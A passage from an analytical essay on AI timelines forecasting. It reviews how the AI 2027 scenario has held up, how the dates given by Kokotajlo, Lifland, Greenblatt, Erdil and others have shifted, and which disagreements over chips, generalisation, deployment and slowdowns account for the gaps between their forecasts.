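The median forecast was much closer to the result than the starting value was in every row except the last, public concern, where predicting no change would have been more accurate. However, the FrontierMath result overstates how well people forecast, because OpenAI announced o3, which scored 24%, while the survey was still open. AI Digest (2025), which ran the survey, reports that the median of the answers given before the announcement was already too low by the end of 2024.

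Longer forecasts have a mixed record. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* concludes that AI researchers, who dated 32 milestones in the 2016 survey, got progress "just right" overall. But errors in both directions can cancel out in an overall tally, and the later miss on mathematics shows how large a single error can be.

### The record of AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario made unusually detailed predictions, so its authors can measure how fast events are following it. In April 2026 they estimated that progress was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the figure at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures were included and how they were combined. A milestone that the scenario reaches after 20 months would take 27 months at 75% of its pace and 33 months at 60%. Counting from April 2025, those delays give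 mid-2027 and early 2028, the dates the update derives for the Automated Coder.

AI 2027 correctly predicted that the automation of coding would dominate early 2026. It put the best Chinese models about six months behind the American ones, and its authors now estimate the gap at about four months. But China hasn't merged its AI projects into one national effort, and AI companies haven't become as secure as the scenario's leading company. Its authors say their largest error was expecting public concern about AI to rise much more than it has. The scenario also underestimated revenue. Its largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's actual revenue at around $65 billion. He considers AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

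The title *AI 2027* has caused confusion about what Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted. They explain in a later note that 2027 was their most likely single year and that their medians were later. If the most likely year has a 15% chance, for example, most of the remaining 85% falls in later years when the forecast is lopsided. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several newspapers compared 2027 with the new model's results in early 2026, which made the group's shift to later dates look larger than it was.

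### How individual dates have moved

The authors' medians have still moved a good deal. The table tracks forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, as well as Ryan Greenblatt, the programmer Andrej Karpathy, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. The dates for Kokotajlo and Lifland are all medians. Their April 2026 dates for TED-AI are approximate, because the authors said only that these had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

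| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | TED-AI: 2028 | TED-AI: 2031 | Greenblatt: 25% chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 |
| Summer 2025 | TED-AI: end of 2029 | TED-AI: 2033 | Greenblatt: 15% for the same event |
| Autumn 2025 | TED-AI: 2030 | TED-AI: 2035 | Karpathy: AI agents that really work are a decade away |
| January 2026 | TED-AI: December 2030; Automated Coder: late 2029 | TED-AI: January 2035; Automated Coder: early 2032 | |
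| April 2026 | TED-AI: mid-2029; Automated Coder: mid-2028 | TED-AI: mid-2033; Automated Coder: mid-2030 | Greenblatt: a little below 30% for the same event |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder: November 2027; SAR: end of 2028 | Automated Coder: January 2030; SAR: about 2030 | |
| November 2026 | SAR: 2027 | SAR: 2027 | Erdil: full automation in 2040 |

Comparing the dates in a column without checking their milestones overstates the change. Lifland's 2035 date is for TED-AI, and the 2027 date he gave within a year is for a SAR, which is an easier milestone. His SAR median moved about three years in three months.

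Other forecasters moved in the same directions. FutureSearch found that most of those it tracks moved their dates later during 2025, and that all who revised them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. Karpathy changed his mind fastest. Wiblin (2026) recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and two months later compared them to a powerful alien tool that was shaking his profession. Wiblin had prepared a video explaining why experts' dates were getting later, but the mood had reversed by the time he published it.

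### Sound updating, or dates that were never firm?

Forecasters should revise their dates when they learn something new, and many of these revisions have a clear cause. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) explains that Greenblatt had thought progress in 2025 might be very fast, and lowered his probability when GPT-5 turned out to be a modest advance. He then expected time horizons to double about every 170 days. On that trend, the best models of spring 2026 would have had horizons of roughly 6 to 10 hours, depending on which version of METR's tasks one starts from. METR measured at least 16 hours in May, and by then Greenblatt had raised his probability again.

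To judge whether a forecaster's jumps are too large, we can check how often they occur. If her probabilities are sound, events she gives a 10% chance should later reach 50% at most one time in five, because half of those that reach 50% should happen, and half of a fifth is 10%. If they reach 50% more often than that, her starting figure was too low. By the same rule, a rise from 15% to 30%, like Greenblatt's, can happen up to half the time.

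Lifland's jump in November was more surprising. In a forecast published with colleagues in August, he gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder, an easier milestone than a SAR, would arrive by June 2027. His probability of a SAR before 2028 can hardly have been much above 10%, yet by November he thought it likely. A sound forecaster can make such a jump, but at most about one time in five. Kokotajlo and the other authors changed their forecasts at the same time, but in response to the same METR report, so their agreement adds little evidence either way.

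Long runs of revisions in one direction are harder to defend, because forecasters who can predict which way they will next change their minds should already have done so. Between 2018 and 2022, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from about 2070 to 2050, 2030, 2029 and then 2027. Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland's moved from 2060 to 2031 in five steps, all toward earlier dates. Either man could have guessed the direction of his next revision after the second or third, which suggests they were reacting too slowly to the evidence. thezvi likewise thinks that forecasters should have made many of the November revisions months earlier.

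Some revisions also had little to do with news about AI. The AI Futures Project says that its December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the previous one, in significant part because it now assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. METR's report eleven months later pointed to a much larger speed-up than the new model predicted, so the earlier assumption may have been better. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo also lowered his guess at the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That brought his forecast forward by about six months (1.6 doublings at four months each), out of a total change of about a year and a half. He based the rest mostly on new measurements.

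Both readings are partly right. The direction of the 2026 revisions reflects real evidence that AI was improving faster than forecasters had expected. But the individual years were never firm, and Lifland's published ranges never implied they were. In August his 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so a change of two or three years in the median is small. Kokotajlo's range was much narrower, from January 2027 to April 2030. His median had moved about two years since January, which suggests his range was too narrow.

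### From next year's score to a distant date

Armstrong and Sotala gave a good reason to distrust long-range AI forecasts: experts rarely become good at a task without feedback. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) later added that experts tend to be overconfident and that models do better than expert judgment. Short-range forecasts do provide feedback. Todd says that he had corrected his two mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate.

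This kind of learning can improve the forecast of a distant date by improving the estimated rate of progress. A 50% time horizon of 16 hours would have to double 12.3 times to be as long as a whole career. Learning that horizons double every four months instead of every seven moves the forecast date about three years earlier. But knowing the doubling time doesn't help anyone decide whether a career-length horizon is enough for AGI, or whether judgment will improve as fast as coding.

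Epoch AI found that in the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later made about equally accurate forecasts. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Some people who expect HLMI later also expect benchmark scores to rise quickly, but doubt that the scores measure AI's ability to do real jobs very well. If two forecasters agree about next year's scores but disagree about what follows, those scores can't be used to tell which of them is right.

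A forecaster can be right about what drives progress and still give a date that looks too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that the parts of Cotra's 2020 model that seemed most doubtful have held up well, including her measure of effective computing power. Yet the model's median was 2053. Davidson's 2023 version, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development, gave 2043, and even that now seems late.

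A correction based on short-range forecasts may also not hold for longer ones. If company leaders' "six months" means six to 18 months, the "five years" they were giving in early 2025 might mean five to 15 years, or 2030 to 2040. But that assumes their errors grow in proportion to the length of the forecast. A leader who is a few months late on products already in development could be much further off about products that still need a new idea.

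Short-range forecasts are most useful when people with different long-range dates disagree about them. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gives a chance of more than 50% that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gives about 20%. If Kokotajlo's figure is 55% and a listener considers the two men equally credible, she should put 73% on Kokotajlo's view if the explosion happens in time (0.55 ÷ 0.75) and 64% on Erdil's if it doesn't (0.80 ÷ 1.25). Even two more years of evidence might therefore leave her far from certain.

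## What forecasters still disagree about once they name the same event

Kokotajlo and Erdil gave odds for the same event, which few forecasters do. Most published dates refer to different milestones under different conditions, and comparing forecasts for the same milestone under the same conditions removes part of the apparent disagreement.

Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, expects AI to improve much faster within a year or two, as it starts to automate AI research the way it has already automated mathematics (*One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). According to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026), he puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. Even people who work on AI safety mostly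 expect more time than that. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a consensus among them that the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

The table gives the latest figures from the main forecasters, starting with the automation of AI research and ending with the automation of everything.

| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Date or probability | Conditions |
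|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| thezvi | November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | None stated |
| Wiblin | July 2026 | Fully automated AI research | "Imaginable" in 2027, "plausible" in 2028 | For 2028, current trends continue |
| Greenblatt | April 2026 | Fully automated AI research | A little below 30% by the end of 2028 | None reported |
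| Cotra | 2026 | An AI lab would do better to fire all its people than to go back to the AI of 2020 | Early 2030 (median) | None reported |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Christiano, reported by Zvi | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | About 1 in 3 within a year | No slowdown |
| Kokotajlo | 2026 | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | None reported |
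| Erdil | 2026 | The same | About 20% before 2029 | None reported |
| Metaculus, reported by 80,000 Hours | February 2026 | One system passes four tests, including a model car | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | None |
| LEAP experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 (median) | It happens before 2100, which they think 80% likely |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 (median) | The same |
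| Kurzweil | 2024 | AI can do anything a person can | 2029 | None |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | None reported |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 | Science continues without major disruption |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | FAOL | 2098 | None |

The dates for automated AI research, at the top of the table, lie within a few years of one another, while those for the automation of everything run from 2029 to 2098. But the agreement about AI research partly reflects who makes such forecasts. 80,000 Hours notes that the median respondent in the 2023 survey of AI researchers gave AI a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, and 10% by 2043. That milestone is close to a SAR, so definitions can't explain the difference between 5% by 2033 and "likely in 2027", though three years of progress explain some of it.

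### One set of beliefs, several dates

A hypothetical forecaster expects a SAR at the end of 2027. She thinks the automated researchers will then need three years to build an AI that matches top experts in other fields, because much of the data about how those experts work is hard to get. She allows four more years for a product that meets LEAP's test for AGI, and another two for most of the panel to agree that it does.

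| Milestone | Assumed wait | Date |
|---|---|---|
| SAR | | End of 2027 |
| TED-AI | 3 years | End of 2030 |
| A product that meets LEAP's test | 4 years | End of 2034 |
| Most of the panel agrees | 2 years | End of 2036 |

All three waits are assumptions chosen for the example, and no forecaster has published them. She could tell one interviewer 2027 and another 2036 without contradicting herself. (If the waits are uncertain and lopsided, as real ones are, her median for the last step would be somewhat later than 2036.)

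The median AGI forecast among LEAP's experts is about 2057, including the chance that AGI never arrives this century. That is thirty years after her date for the SAR, and her waits account for nine of those years. To agree with the panel, she would have to more than triple the waits or move the SAR later. The milestones differ by definition, but the time between them depends on facts about AI and the economy.

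The order of the two milestones isn't completely settled. LEAP's test requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional, whereas a TED-AI has to match the top experts. If chips were cheap and companies sold their best models promptly, a product could pass LEAP's test before anyone had built a TED-AI.

### Debates about one event

The clearest comparison comes from *AI Timelines*, a November 2023 dialogue in which Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil all forecast when AI could automate 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed at the time. Kokotajlo's median was 2027, Cotra's was 2036 and Erdil's was 2063. Each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question.

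In March 2025, Erdil debated his colleague Matthew Barnett in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*. He recalled those threefold gaps and found a similar one between himself and Barnett. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives Barnett 10 to 15 years until AI transforms the economy and Erdil 30 to 35 or more. It attributes their disagreement to different views on whether agency, the ability to pursue goals over a long period in unfamiliar situations, is a much harder problem than specialised skill.

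Erdil gave late dates but still expected a lot from AI. He and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded Mechanize to automate work, rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion but predicted that the economy would double every year or two. According to Epoch AI, Mechanize and Lifland differ crucially on how much one can infer about progress towards HLMI from a benchmark score.

Narayanan, Kapoor and three AI 2027 authors, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, agreed in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* that AI does better on benchmarks than at real work, but they disagreed about how much better. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The AI 2027 authors think some benchmarks, including the tasks behind METR's time horizons, are important evidence of how close automation is.

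Events since 2023 have favoured the earlier dates. A later review published with *AI Timelines* found that Kokotajlo's predictions for 2024 were somewhat too aggressive, but that progress was substantially faster than in Erdil's median scenario. Erdil now forecasts full automation in 2040, 23 years before the date he had given for remote jobs (2063), although full automation should be harder. He and Kokotajlo are now far fewer years apart, but they still disagree about much the same thing.

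### Chips for experiments

If AI researchers need many more chips before they can make discoveries faster, automating a laboratory will change little at first. Wiblin says that replacing all of Anthropic's staff with AI might only double its rate of progress, or might raise it tenfold or twentyfold. A simple model shows what separates those answers. Suppose AI multiplies research labour by 1,000 while the stock of chips stays fixed. Progress then speeds up by a factor of

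1000ʷ

where *w* is the weight of labour in research and chips have the remaining weight. A *w* of 0.1 gives a doubling, 0.33 gives a tenfold speed-up and 0.43 a twentyfold one. Wiblin reads Anthropic's documentation for Mythos as implying that chips matter more than staff by some margin. That puts *w* below one half, which is consistent with all three.

Christiano's forecast is on the early side. He thinks the doubled pace at Anthropic already accounts for the slowing effects of diminishing returns and chip shortages, and that ten years of progress could happen in one. Wiblin offers a counterexample from a researcher, who told him that work that took a year of his PhD a decade ago would now take an afternoon, though the field has advanced at a roughly constant pace.

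According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, but Anthropic could have spent the money on experiments and staff. If so, part of the acceleration came from increased spending, and Anthropic would have to keep increasing its spending to sustain it.

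Forecasters should move towards earlier dates if a company's progress kept speeding up through a year in which its supply of chips for experiments grew no faster than before, and towards later dates if progress followed spending. Anthropic may already have useful evidence, but according to thezvi, it redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. Outsiders may get a test around 2030, when Wiblin expects AI to use so much of the world's chip production that companies can't keep adding computing power at today's rate.

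### From checkable work to judgement

The debaters differ most clearly over whether training AI on tasks that a computer can score also makes it better at work without clear scores. If it does, more of the same training might be enough for TED-AI. Christiano's forecast leans that way, since he cites AI's recent research results in mathematics and computer science as one of his two main reasons for moving his dates earlier. Erdil, Narayanan and Kapoor expect much less of this improvement to carry over. Wiblin says nobody outside the AI companies knows how large the effect is.

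He also shows that one of the best pieces of evidence for early dates is weaker than it looks. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, but that figure covers only cases where the researchers thought they had chosen badly. Where they thought they had chosen well, AI improved on their choice 20% of the time. If researchers choose badly in a quarter of cases, AI would improve on 31% of all decisions (0.25 × 64% + 0.75 × 20%). AI models also judged the decisions, though they could see how each line of research had turned out.

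Tests of whole jobs show a similar gap. On GDPval, a set of well-specified professional tasks, AI graders prefer the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. On AA-Briefcase, where each task is about a month of office work with thousands of disorganised files, the same model did everything required only about 3% of the time.

Andon Labs has put AI in charge of real businesses. The AI running its café in Stockholm hired two baristas and dealt with Swedish bureaucracy, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that can't cook them, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Wiblin would see a profit at such a business as a big sign that AI is close to doing entire jobs. But a single café is a noisy test, because most new cafés run by people fail too. Several AI-run shops that did as well as similar shops run by people would be much better evidence.

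The trend matters more than today's failures. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending-machine business, the best models now finish with about $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier. The designers think a good human player could make over $60,000, a level AI would pass with another tenfold rise. But without a common scale for orderly and messy work, nobody can say whether the gap between AI's performance on the two is closing. If the share of AA-Briefcase projects that AI completes rose from 3% to 50% in a year, a sceptic should move her dates much earlier. If it stayed below 10% while mathematics and coding scores kept climbing, Kokotajlo should move his later.

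LEAP's answers suggest that its members side with the sceptics, since they expect most of the wait for AGI to come after AI can do long software tasks. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, twenty years before the panel's conditional date for AGI. Claude Mythos Preview managed tasks of just over three hours in May. If task length keeps doubling every 131 days, AI will reach eight hours about six months later, so the experts' 2030 looks several years too late. But moving their AGI date earlier by the same amount would still leave it in the second half of the 2040s.

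### From the laboratory to the workplace

Deployment hardly affects the date of a SAR, because an AI company can use its own model as soon as it is ready. The models behind Anthropic's acceleration were still unreleased when METR reported on them, according to The Indian Express, and three had finished training between July and October. LEAP's test requires a product on sale, so its date includes any delay before release. Transformative AI also requires firms to change how they work, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades, whereas Clark expects successful AI-run companies by late 2027.

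Sales support Clark up to a point. In May, Anthropic's annualized revenue was $47 billion, and Wiblin calculates that it had been growing at a pace of 85-fold a year. Todd's figure of about $65 billion for September implies that growth since May had slowed to a pace of 2.6-fold a year. That is still extraordinary for a company of that size, but the slowdown shows how little a few months of rapid adoption can establish.

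Revenue also doesn't show whether AI is a tool that every programmer uses or a replacement for programmers. A better sign of fast deployment would be large employers giving whole jobs to AI and keeping the arrangement after a year of mistakes and complaints. If firms instead kept buying AI for individual tasks while its measured abilities doubled several more times, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

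### Whether anyone slows down

Some apparent disagreements about technology may be about politics. thezvi puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50% and presents this as a disagreement with the AI Futures Project, whose forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown. Suppose he thought a SAR was 60% likely without a slowdown and 10% likely with one, and put the chance of a slowdown at 25%. His overall figure would be 47.5%, even though he agreed that a SAR was likely without a slowdown. LEAP and Metaculus also allow for a slowdown, so their dates already reflect how likely their forecasters think one is.

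The early dates depend on development continuing at full speed, but several of the people who give them hope to slow it down. Christiano and Amodei want to slow down now, and more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement calling for international work on the tools needed to manage the pace of development. But The Indian Express reports that President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, oppose a slowdown, and both have great influence over the supply of chips.

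The proposals have since become more concrete. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that by early December Amodei had followed his September call for a slowdown with a list of five things legislation should include, and OpenAI had released figures on its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it falls as models improve. OpenAI suggested that perplexity could help the industry control its pace, and a shared measure of progress would make an agreement easier to enforce.

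Essays and signatures shouldn't move a forecast much, because companies give up little by writing or signing them. If a leading company postponed a large training run that it had the chips to start, and its rivals didn't use the time to overtake it, the chance of a slowdown should rise considerably. A law that limited the pace of development and gave inspectors access to the companies' internal models should also raise it considerably. The length of the delay would matter too. Six months could move a SAR from late 2027 into 2028, but would hardly affect a forecast of AGI in the 2050s.
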